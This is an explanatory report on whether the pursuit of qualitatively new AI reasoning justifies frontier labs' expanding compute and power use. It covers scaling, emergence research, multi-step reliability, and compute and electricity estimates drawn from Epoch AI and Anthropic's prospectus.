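# Whether the goal of high-level reasoning justifies frontier AI labs' growing use of compute and power

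## The claim, its premises and the terms needed to judge it

Frontier AI labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Their main products are large language models, programs with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers (parameters) that produce text or computer code one small piece at a time. Training and running these models takes a vast amount of calculation, called compute, which is done on specialised chips in data centres. The largest data centres draw as much electricity as a city.

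Frontier AI labs are quickly expanding both their compute and their electricity supply. One reason they give is that more compute leads to machines that reason at a high level, such as machines that can prove new theorems or find the flaw in a long argument. On this view, nobody could achieve such reasoning with less electricity, less money or less danger from more capable machines, and the reasoning is worth all three.

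Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, set out the technical half of this view in a November 2026 post. In his account, a lab builds a large computer, uses it to train a model that predicts text, and then draws out the abilities that have formed inside the model. He holds that surprising new abilities come mainly from getting better at the prediction task. In the same post, he asks labs to agree on limits to that progress until people can monitor the models better, so someone can accept the technical half and still want limits on the expansion.

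From here on, "power" means electrical power, measured in watts. People in the field also use the word for what a model can do, which this report calls "capability". A gigawatt is a billion watts, about the output of one large nuclear reactor. Power is the rate at which chips use electricity, while compute is the total calculation they do, so running them for twice as long at the same power doubles the compute.

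### Five premises

Written out in full, the justification has five premises.

1. The labs are buying the compute for the sake of reasoning.
2. More compute improves measured performance.
3. The improvement includes qualitatively new reasoning, meaning an ability to solve a kind of problem that earlier models could not solve at any realistic number of attempts.
4. That reasoning needs the compute, and no cheaper route would produce it.
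5. The result is worth the costs and the risks.

The argument needs all five premises, and any one of them can be false while the others are true. Suppose a lab uses most of the capacity in its new data centres to answer routine questions from paying customers. Premise 1 is then false for most of the compute, even if the rest serves reasoning well. The data centres may still be a sound investment, but the justification would be serving customers rather than pursuing high-level reasoning.

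Premise 2 is the easiest to measure, but showing that it is true does not show that premises 3 and 4 are. Suppose an older model solves each problem in a hard set once in a hundred attempts, and a new model trained with ten times the compute solves each one sixty times in a hundred. On a test that allows one attempt per problem, the score rises from 1% to 60%. But someone who ran the older model a hundred times on each problem would have found at least one correct answer about 63% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), provided they could recognise it. The new model is far more useful, but it solves no problem that the older model could not, so in this example premise 2 is true and premise 3 is false.

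Premise 4 depends on the alternatives. Even if ten times the compute does produce a new ability, a better training method or cleaner data might have produced it with the original amount. A case from 2024 shows how hard this can be to judge. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* reports that Google described its mid-sized Gemini 1.5 Pro as broadly level with Gemini 1.0 Ultra, its largest earlier model. Google seems to have reached similar performance with less compute. But the article also cites SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, as saying that Anthropic trained a large model called Claude 3.5 Opus, kept it in-house and used its output to improve the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If that is how small models get good, they depend on large ones, and counting only a small model's own compute leaves out much of the total.

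Premise 5 is partly a value judgement, so no benchmark can settle it. A person can accept the first four premises and reject the fifth because they think the benefits go to too few people or the risk of losing control of such machines is too high. Someone else may doubt that anything qualitatively new has appeared and still think the expansion worthwhile, because cheap, reliable, ordinary reasoning is very valuable. That is a different justification from the one at issue, and may be a better one.

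### How labs make and use a model, and where the compute goes

The work starts with pretraining, for which software splits a very large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and GPT-4 about 100,000, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. At each position in the text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. It repeats this over trillions of tokens.

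Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and does little else on request. In *The Pre-Training Wall and the Treadmill After It*, the podcaster Bell recalls using GPT-3 to write tweets about articles. A plain instruction did not work, so Bell had to paste in two articles, each followed by a sample tweet, and then the new article, so that a tweet was the natural continuation.

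Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, explains that pretraining compute is roughly proportional to the number of active parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens. Active parameters are those the model uses to process a given token, and many current models use only some of their parameters for each one. For example, the model in Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) has a trillion parameters and uses 35 billion for each token. A lab with more compute can therefore make the model bigger, train it on more text, or do both.

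Models are trained further after pretraining, and reinforcement learning (RL) is now the largest part of that training. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, describes it in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* as the stage at which models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants.

In the version that matters most for reasoning, the model produces many attempts at a task and an automatic check scores each one, for instance by comparing the final answer with a known solution or running the code against tests. The algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. Most of the compute goes into producing attempts. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, the podcaster Dwarkesh puts the number at hundreds to thousands per task. He compares the process to a way of making training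 data, in which compute generates the attempts, the check selects the good ones, and the model trains on those.

Dwarkesh adds that the model must already have some chance of reaching a correct solution. Much of the dispute over premise 3 depends on this condition. A model that succeeds once in 200 attempts will produce about five successes to learn from in 1,000 attempts. But if it never succeeds, and the check only marks answers right or wrong, the algorithm has nothing to reinforce.

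Inference is the use of the finished model. A lab trains each model once but needs more compute for inference every time the model answers. Every token of an answer requires a pass through the active parameters, so longer answers and bigger models take more compute. In late 2024, according to Understanding AI, Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for its large Claude 3 Opus and $4 for its small Claude 3.5 Haiku. A user or a lab can use extra inference compute on a hard problem, without changing the parameters, by letting the model write out a long chain of thought before its answer, by running many separate attempts and choosing among them, or by setting many copies to work together as agents.

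These uses compete for the same chips. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes a three-way trade-off between pretraining, later training and inference. Labs also need chips for the many smaller experiments they run to choose a training recipe. "More compute" can mean more of any of these, and evidence for increasing one does not necessarily support increasing another.

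### FLOP, loss and the ECI

The unit of compute is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as multiplying two numbers. By a common rule of thumb, pretraining takes six FLOP per active parameter per token, so a model with 100 billion active parameters and 10 trillion training tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Answering takes about two FLOP per active parameter per token, so a 10,000-token answer from the same model takes about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. At the top of the range, 10²⁷ FLOP is what an ordinary laptop would do in 30 million years, according to Transformer. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less, according to ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article.

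A FLOP count measures how much computation a lab uses. Two labs can use the same number of FLOP and produce models of very different quality because one has better methods or data. That lab is usually said to have higher compute efficiency, meaning it needs less compute to reach a given level of performance.

Loss, or log-perplexity, measures how well a model predicts text that was not in its training data. The loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that really came next. The loss on a text is the average over all its tokens, and lower is better. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69. A model that had learnt nothing and gave equal probability to each of 50,000 tokens would score 10.8. OpenAI gives GPT-4 a loss of about 0.91 on the company's own code, which corresponds to a typical probability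 of 40% for the correct next token.

Loss can never reach zero on real text, because people's next words are not fully predictable, and no one knows exactly how low it can go. Loss also depends on the test text and on how the software splits it into tokens, so two labs' figures are comparable only if they share both. More importantly, loss measures only pretraining. As Kaplan points out, it does not cover the RL that follows, and OpenAI concedes that chain-of-thought reasoning drastically raises capability without changing the loss.

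Judging the finished model requires a measure of its performance on tasks. A single benchmark (a standard set of test problems) works poorly over long periods because models go from scoring near zero to scoring near 100% within a few years. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this problem by combining benchmarks (41, according to Epoch AI) into one scale. The benchmarks can be linked because some models have been tested on several of them. Each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope s, each model gets a capability C, and a statistical fit chooses the values that bring the expected scores, 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D))), as close as possible to the actual scores. When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the expected score is one half.

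GPT-5 mini, at its medium setting, has an ECI of about 142. In Epoch AI's data, it scores 78% on a set of mock mathematics competition problems and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder mathematics benchmark, so the difficulty of the mock competition set should be below 142 and that of FrontierMath above it. The even smaller GPT-5 nano, with an ECI of about 139, scores 8% on FrontierMath.

A score of 142 is meaningful only in comparison with other models' scores, because Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When the index appeared, a five-point difference corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Developers can inflate a score by training towards popular benchmarks, and a specialised model may score low despite being excellent at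 its speciality. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, from abstatisticalconsulting, explains that Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI, which follows the same method but adds internal benchmarks. A rise on either index supports premise 2 but doesn't settle premise 3, because a model's score also rises when it becomes more reliable at familiar problems.

### From pretraining to reasoning and back, 2020 to 2026

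In 2020 a group of researchers, most of them at OpenAI, published a paper on what they called scaling laws. Loss fell along a smooth power-law curve as compute, data and model size grew, so every tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by about the same percentage. Bell stresses that this helped labs raise funds, because they could now show investors a graph with money, in effect, along the bottom. In 2022 Google's DeepMind used a model called Chinchilla to show that each compute budget has a best model size, and that labs had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained on. Labs responded with smaller models and more data, as Epoch AI notes, and kept scaling. Up to GPT-4, each numbered GPT model was about a hundred times the scale of the one before.

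The next step went less well. In 2023 OpenAI began training Orion, a very large model it intended to release as GPT-5. By late 2024 Bloomberg and The Information were reporting disappointment with large training runs at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and one of the people most closely associated with scaling, told a conference that pretraining in its current form would end because there is only one internet to train on. OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5 instead, at a high price and to a lukewarm reception.

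In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first of what the industry calls reasoning models. By Epoch AI's count, the highest ECI among all models rose by 14 points a year from then on, compared with 6 for models without the new techniques. The label "reasoning model" covers several changes, which Epoch AI lists as more inference compute, heavier use of RL, and models writing out their reasoning before answering. These changes arrived within a few months of each other, so it is hard to credit any one of them with the faster pace.

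OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on a single base model, GPT-4o, according to SemiAnalysis, which attributes 18 months of the company's gains to reinforcement learning (RL) and other training after pretraining alone. GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. According to Transformer, OpenAI paused scaling up pretraining because RL was for a time the cheaper way to improve a model and because chips were scarce. A pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have occupied, for months, at least 200,000 of the roughly 500,000 chips that OpenAI had at the start of 2025.

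Pretraining gains resumed in 2026. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi dates the turn at OpenAI to GPT-5.3, after almost three years of little change. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the company's loss has since fallen about seven times faster than before. OpenAI attributes this mostly to long-running research and investment in compute. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests a less dramatic explanation, that OpenAI fixed a two-year-old pretraining problem around March 2026 and then used a backlog of ideas and idle capacity all at once. Work on RL also continued. In June 2026 Microsoft AI described a programme that scales both pretraining and RL, in which performance during RL rose by a roughly constant amount each time compute increased by the same factor.

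## What would count as a qualitatively new reasoning ability

Premise 3 of the justification is that more compute produces qualitatively new reasoning. To test this, "qualitatively new" has to be defined so that a real model could pass or fail. A loose definition would include any model that beats the last one on a benchmark, while a very strict one would exclude most human mathematicians, who also mostly combine known methods.

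### Reasoning and recall

Reasoning here means reaching a correct conclusion through intermediate steps that the model did not simply recall. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) defines it more precisely, as a search in which each intermediate result affects what to try next and when to stop. For example, someone looking for a counterexample tries a case, sees why it fails and uses that to choose the next one, without knowing in advance how many cases it will take.

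Many questions on so-called reasoning tests don't require reasoning. For example, one question in MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. Someone who has never seen the phrase "appeal to ignorance" can't work out the answer. The same question can also test reasoning in one model and recall in another, depending on how many similar questions each has seen. Nwadike and colleagues point out that a model that has seen three school maths problems of some type may have to reason through the fourth, but after 10,000 of them it may need only a familiar pattern to solve the next.

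A tester can partly rule out memorization by changing the names and numbers in a problem, or by using problems that people wrote after the lab collected its training data. Checking the steps as well as the answer also helps. The steps should be valid, with each following from what came before, and faithful, meaning that they actually led to the answer and were not made up afterwards.

Recall and reasoning are hard to separate inside a model. *Reason to Rote* (2025) describes models that learnt four-digit addition from data containing some wrong answers. The models memorised the wrong answers but still computed the ordinary intermediate results, and interfering with those computations damaged the memorised answers too. Signs of memorisation therefore don't rule out reasoning. A fairer test is whether the model still succeeds on problems that memory cannot help it solve.

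### Four meanings of "high-level"

"High-level" can refer to length, difficulty, invention or transfer, and people often slide from one to another.

Length is the number of steps that depend on each other. Adding up 500 numbers is long but not deep. Difficulty is how hard it is to find the right steps, and even a very hard problem can have a two-line solution. Invention means introducing a concept or construction that the problem did not supply, as when a mathematician defines a new kind of object to prove something about the old ones. Transfer means reasoning well in a setting unlike anything in training.

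A task's length is an imperfect guide to its difficulty, even in the best-known measure of AI progress, the 50% time horizon that METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, publishes for software tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) re-analysed METR's results on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

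The meaning matters because labs promise different things. A company selling software agents can do very well with gains in length alone. A company that justifies a new data centre by the science it will produce needs at least gains in difficulty, and probably some invention or transfer.

### New, or just better

If a "qualitatively new" ability is one that earlier models lack at any realistic number of attempts, anyone claiming to have found one has to specify the problems, the earlier models, the number of attempts and the help the models get. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, similarly criticizes loose claims about "emergent" abilities, which often leave out what is being scaled, which questions are used and how success is measured.

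It is hard to say how many failed attempts show that a model cannot solve a problem. Even after 1,000 failures in a row, its true success rate could be as high as about 0.3%, so "cannot" always means "succeeds too rarely for us to detect". The realistic number of attempts also depends on the stakes. For the model with 100 billion active parameters in the earlier example, generating a million 10,000-token answers would take about a three-thousandth of its pretraining compute. A lab could easily do that for a famous open problem with an automatic checker, but ten attempts may be too many for a customer waiting on a bug fix.

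Three kinds of improvement can look like a new ability without being one:

- **Reliability:** the model succeeds more often on problems that earlier models solved occasionally.
- **Speed:** the model reaches the same solutions sooner or more cheaply. This can be worth a great deal, but cheaper attempts also raise the number that is realistic, including for an older model.
- **Elicitation:** a better prompt, tool or round of later training brings out something the model could already do.

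Elicitation causes the most confusion because labs usually change their elicitation methods and their models together. OpenAI says it built reasoning models because GPT-4 could already make productive use of a chain of thought. A fair comparison would therefore give the older model the newer prompts and tools too. Researchers also disagree about whether RL only elicits existing abilities or also adds new ones.

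### The emergence debate

The argument over new abilities goes back to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, in which Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of tasks on which small models scored no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that it couldn't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On a test of short additions, subtractions and multiplications, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOP.

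Wei and colleagues' best case for scale is a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 scored at about chance, and its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the reason. Google's PaLM later beat chance with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and no major change of design. But Wei and colleagues also warned that the scale at which an ability appears isn't fixed, and that better data might lower it. That warning counts against premise 4, that the reasoning needs the compute.

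*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of the apparent jumps in ability came from the scoring. Suppose a task has a five-digit answer and the model gets each digit right with probability p. If only a perfect answer counts, and errors are independent, the expected score is p⁵. As p rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 over three model sizes, the score goes from 3% to 17% to 59%, which looks like a sudden jump. Over the same three models, the average number of wrong digits falls in a straight line, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5.

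"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether apparent jumps in ability result from how performance is scored, using GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. Performance improved smoothly with model size when the score counted wrong tokens instead of requiring a perfect answer. With the all-or-nothing score but many more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. More than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under just two metrics, exact match and multiple choice. The paper also produced "emergent" abilities in image-processing networks by setting a high enough pass mark. It does not claim that real emergence is impossible.

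Before Schaeffer and colleagues published their critique, Wei and colleagues had already considered all-or-nothing scoring and thought it an incomplete explanation, partly because jumps also occur on classification tasks, where there is no long answer to get partly right. Schaeffer and colleagues could answer that multiple-choice scoring has a hard threshold too. But *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reported jumps on MMLU that still appeared under two continuous measures, one of which was the probability the model gave to the correct choice. Performance stayed flat until pretraining loss fell below a certain level, after which performance improved.

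OpenAI reports that its models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics when their loss on OpenAI's own code reached about 0.76. It expects further abilities at 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be. OpenAI drew up this list of thresholds afterwards, and the list does not show what a model at 0.80 would have done on the same problems with many more attempts.

Later work suggests that both camps were partly right. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models on addition, varying the random seed at each model size, and tested them on longer sums than any in training. At many sizes, the models split into a group that could add the longer sums and a group that could not, even on a continuous measure of error. The share of successful models rose gradually with size. A jump in ability from one model to a larger one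 can therefore be real even though the probability of success changes smoothly, and a lab that trains one huge model sees only one of the possible outcomes at that size. Extremely small models never succeeded, so some minimum size was necessary, but it was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

The same researchers found a similar split on MMLU, mainly because some models had learnt to answer in the multiple-choice format and others had not. Learning the format is a real jump, but hardly one in reasoning.

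*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined what changes inside small language models when they suddenly improve at tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence. The probability of the right answer rose sharply when several attention heads, the parts of a model that select which earlier tokens to use, learned the right pattern. Copying those patterns into a version of the model saved just before the jump made most of the ability appear early. Larger models learned the patterns sooner and more often.

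A smooth loss curve doesn't rule out such jumps. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2026) trained a model to add three-digit numbers. Grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves revealed when the model learnt each digit position, but not when it learnt to carry. The researchers then split the loss by direction of movement in parameter space and grouped the examples again. One group consisted almost entirely of sums with a carry, and these improved together. If a model makes many such breakthroughs at different times, its total loss looks smooth. However, their models had only 9 million and 40 million parameters, and carrying is much simpler than proving theorems.

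All this concerns how suddenly an ability appears, which matters for safety because a sudden ability is hard to prepare for. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, notes that when abilities appear suddenly, tests on a half-trained model offer limited assurance about the finished one. But Premise 3 doesn't depend on suddenness. An ability that improves smoothly from one success in a trillion attempts to one in two is new by any practical standard, while a sudden jump may only mean that the model has learnt the expected answer format, such as writing "B" instead of a sentence.

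### Fifty steps in a row

The question is hardest for long arguments in which every step must be right. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and cannot correct a mistake. It then completes t steps with probability pᵗ. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) shows that this probability falls to a chosen level s after ln s / ln p steps.

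| Success per step | Length at 50% success | Success over 50 steps | Success over 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | about 7 steps | 0.5% | about 1 in 10²³ |
| 0.99 | 69 steps | 60.5% | 0.7% |
| 0.999 | 693 steps | 95.1% | 60.6% |

Going from 0.90 to 0.99 turns near-certain failure over 50 steps into likely success. Is that a new ability?

The case against calling this a new ability is that the weaker model can already do every kind of step, and usually does. In 200 attempts at the whole task, it has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. If someone can check each step and have the model retry the wrong ones, it needs only about 56 tries in total to finish all 50 steps. On this view, the stronger model is only more reliable, and a lab could have gotten the same result by adding a checker to the weaker one.

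The case for "yes" starts from the last column, where the weaker model would need about 10²³ attempts to get through 500 steps, more than any lab will ever make. Some conclusions require long arguments with no known shortcut, and often nobody can tell that step 40 was wrong until step 400 fails. A student who gets one line of algebra in ten wrong can't do advanced physics. On this view, reliability is part of the ability to reason at length.

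By the definition above, the 50-step jump is not a new ability, because 200 attempts are realistic if someone can recognise the right answer. The 500-step jump is a new ability unless the steps are easy to check one at a time. So the same gain in reliability can be an improvement on one task and a new ability on another.

Real models depart from the simple formula. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary of words with numbers attached and asked them to keep a running total as words came in, a task that required no knowledge or planning. Most models got the first step almost perfectly right. Yet the best model in the main test, answering without a chain of thought, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns, partly because models became more likely to make mistakes when their context contained their own earlier mistakes. Bigger models lasted longer but still had this problem. Models trained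 to reason before answering did not, and GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps in one go. The researchers conclude that failures on long, simple tasks are failures of execution and shouldn't count as an inability to reason. That conclusion supports the "no" side on what the failures mean, but the results also give the labs some evidence that scale lets models complete longer tasks.

We can't infer the reliability of a single step from time horizons either. Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a human. If so, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time should be about a third of the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time, and the length for 99% success about a seventieth. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the 80%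 length was a quarter to a sixth of the 50% length. Ord gave up the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after a new analysis seemed to show that agents fail less often later in a task.

That conclusion may not hold, because *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proved that such curves cannot show whether failure rates fall within individual tasks. If some tasks are easier than others of the same length, the easy ones make up most of the long successes, so failure rates appear to fall even when they are constant within every task. Running each task several times would help, given some further assumptions.

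Results from repeated runs also weaken the argument from 200 attempts. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases a model either passed every run of a METR task or failed every run. The figure would be about 60% if runs were independent and success depended only on the model and the length of the task. Some of the gap must arise because tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. Still, a model that fails once often fails again, perhaps at the same step, so 200 attempts may be equivalent to far fewer independent ones.

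### Three hard cases

Suppose a model proves a theorem once in 5,000 tries. Random typing would almost never produce a valid proof, so the model has narrowed the search enormously, but something still has to identify the correct attempt. If an automatic proof checker can do this, the model and checker together can prove the theorem. Without a checker, nobody can find the correct proof among the 4,999 wrong ones. To show that the ability is new, a lab would have to run the earlier model at least 5,000 times too, and preferably far more. If the earlier model succeeds once in 500,000 tries and the lab can afford that many, the new model is a hundred times more efficient but doesn't have a new ability.

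**A proof that recombines known techniques** involves no invention in the sense used here, but it can still be difficult. Choosing six techniques from 200 and applying them in the right order means searching about 64 trillion sequences, and Nwadike and colleagues count this kind of search as reasoning. Such a proof can also reflect a new ability. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a hypothesis that networks learn skills separately, so a model can't do a task that needs several skills until it has them all. Lacking one technique could then keep a model from solving a whole class of problems. So even if an AI-written proof from 2026 only recombines known techniques, an earlier model might not have been able to find it.

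Some models solve a problem only with a code interpreter, which runs programs that the model writes and returns the results. People reason with pencil and paper, and Nwadike and colleagues likewise count a visible record of tool use as reasoning. But the ability belongs to the model and the interpreter together, and if the older model also succeeds once it has the interpreter, the tool made the difference. The model does the hard part if it reduces an infinite problem to a million cases and has a program check them, but it only has to write a loop if the question already lists the cases.

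### What evidence would count

A convincing case for a qualitatively new reasoning ability would include most of the following:

- The new model solves several problems of the same kind, including variants that people wrote after its training data ended. A single success could come from luck or from an obscure source in the data.
- Earlier models fail on those problems after thousands of attempts each, with the same tools, the same checker and the best prompts anyone has found for them.
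- Experts or a proof checker confirm the steps, and a search of the literature turns up no earlier solution.
- If the older model can already do every individual step, it still fails when someone checks its steps and lets it retry.
- If a lab credits compute, it compares models that differ in compute and little else, ideally with several training runs at each size.

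## What the labs are building and what they use it for

If premise 1 is right that the labs are buying compute for reasoning, most of it should go towards making models reason better. The labs publish little about how they use their compute. But Anthropic filed for a stock-market listing in October 2026, and its prospectus (Form S-1) and estimates by Epoch AI give a fair idea of how much compute there is, who uses it and for what.

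### How much compute the labs have

OpenAI is the only frontier lab that has disclosed several years of its capacity in watts. It had about 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). About 1.5 million American homes could run on 1.9 GW. Newer chips do more calculation per watt, so OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold over those two years while its power grew nine- or tenfold.

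Epoch AI compares labs that use different chips by converting their chips into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. Its median estimates for December 2025 are 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's frontier lab and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. These estimates are rough, and Epoch AI thinks DeepMind could have had anything from 1.0 to 2.5 million.

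Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the five labs together had about 6 million H100-equivalents, probably less than half of the AI compute running worldwide. The rest likely includes compute used by smaller developers, companies that run open-weight models, and social media recommender systems. Much of the AI building boom has nothing to do with frontier labs, so it can't all be attributed to the pursuit of reasoning.

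But the labs' share is growing. Forecasts that Epoch AI cited in May 2026 put OpenAI and Anthropic at 5 to 6 GW each by the end of 2026.

The largest AI data center in November 2026 was a campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon runs for Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists it at about 1,037 MW, ahead of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 at 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 824 MW. San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. The data center figures cover only the computing hardware, and cooling and other overheads add 20 to 40% at peak. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should pass 2,200 MW in 2028.

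Spending has grown just as fast. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which own many of the data centres that the labs rent, spent $413 billion on capital expenditures in 2025, up 84% in a year. Quartz (2026) reports projections of $600 billion to $700 billion for 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026.

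Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that the compute used in the largest individual training runs has grown about fivefold a year. This trend has diverged from the growth in data centres since 2024.

### From FLOP to electricity

To finish a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days (8.64 million seconds), the chips together must deliver about 1.16 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second.

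An H100 can do at most 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second at the precision labs commonly use for training. It never sustains that rate, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that pretraining achieves 15 to 35% of the peak on a version of the chip with slower connections. At 35%, each chip delivers about 3.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so the run needs about 334,000 chips.

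Dividing OpenAI's 1.9 GW by its 1.743 million H100-equivalents gives 1.09 kW each, which should already include cooling, since OpenAI's figure is for whole data centres. At that rate, the run draws about 365 MW and uses about 0.87 TWh over 2,400 hours, or 100 days (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours). San Diego uses a little over twice that in the same period.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumed utilisation and hardware. At 15% utilisation, the same run would need 780,000 chips, 850 MW and 2 TWh. Older hardware also uses more power for the same compute. By the same calculation, OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2023 needed about 1.9 kW per H100-equivalent. At that rate, the run would need about 650 MW instead of 365 MW.

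Even so, a run of this size uses only a small share of the labs' current computing capacity. At 35% utilisation, the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could have completed about 19 such runs in a year, so the labs are evidently using most of their chips for other work.

### Experiments, customers and final runs

A final training run is the one that produces the released model. Before it, labs use compute to run smaller experiments, train models that fail or are never released, and generate artificial training data. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development (R&D) compute in 2024, of which only about a tenth went to final runs. They found the same pattern at MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies that disclose their R&D compute in their listing documents.

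| Company and period | Serving users | R&D | Final runs as share of R&D compute spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | less than half | more than half | 10% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about half | about half | no estimate |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 40% | 60% | no estimate |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at most 27%, plus up to 7% for free use | at least 66% | no estimate |
| MiniMax, 2025 (nine months) | 21% | 79% | 23% |
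| Z.ai, 2025 (six months) | 5% | 95% | 12% |

Anthropic's 2025 figures, $4.1 billion for R&D compute and $2.7 billion for inference, come from press reports compiled by Epoch AI. The 2026 figures are estimates from the prospectus, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The last column covers slightly different periods from the others. It also measures spending. Experiments tend to keep chips less busy than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending.

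Final training runs, popularly pictured as a giant data centre spending months on one model, are a small part of what the labs' chips do. If OpenAI still spent a tenth of its R&D compute on these runs in 2025, they took about 5% of its total compute. If the share of R&D compute that Anthropic spends on them in 2026 is between OpenAI's and MiniMax's, they would take 7 to 15% of its total.

Anthropic devotes two thirds of its compute to training, research and internal use rather than to serving customers. OpenAI's compute was split about evenly between the two in 2025. Anthropic's case is the better evidence for premise 1, because the company says customers want more compute than it can supply, so it could have sold more of its capacity. Its choice reduced revenue at the time, although better models presumably bring in more later. Anthropic doesn't disclose how it decides the split.

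Premise 1, in its simple form, is false for the half of OpenAI's compute that serves users. Some users do set hard problems, and the compute is then used for reasoning, but of a kind the model could already do.

A defender of the labs can reply that customers pay for the research. Anthropic had $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026 and kept 66% of it, or about $10.8 billion, after paying for serving, partner fees and marketing. That is well above the $5.9 billion or more it spent on compute for training, research and internal use. Without the $2.4 billion it spent on serving, it would have had far less money for that other compute.

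The reply fairly describes how the labs pay their bills, but it makes the amount of serving compute depend on how many people want the product. A lab with another source of money, such as a government, could do the same research with about a quarter fewer chips than Anthropic has, or half as many as OpenAI has. The split also suggests that a regulator could, at least on paper, slow the research without affecting customers. But Anthropic runs its chips as a single pool for all workloads, so an outsider would find it hard to check which chip was doing what.

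### Smaller training runs, larger budgets

GPT-5 took less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI thinks the same is very likely true of the whole final run, RL included.

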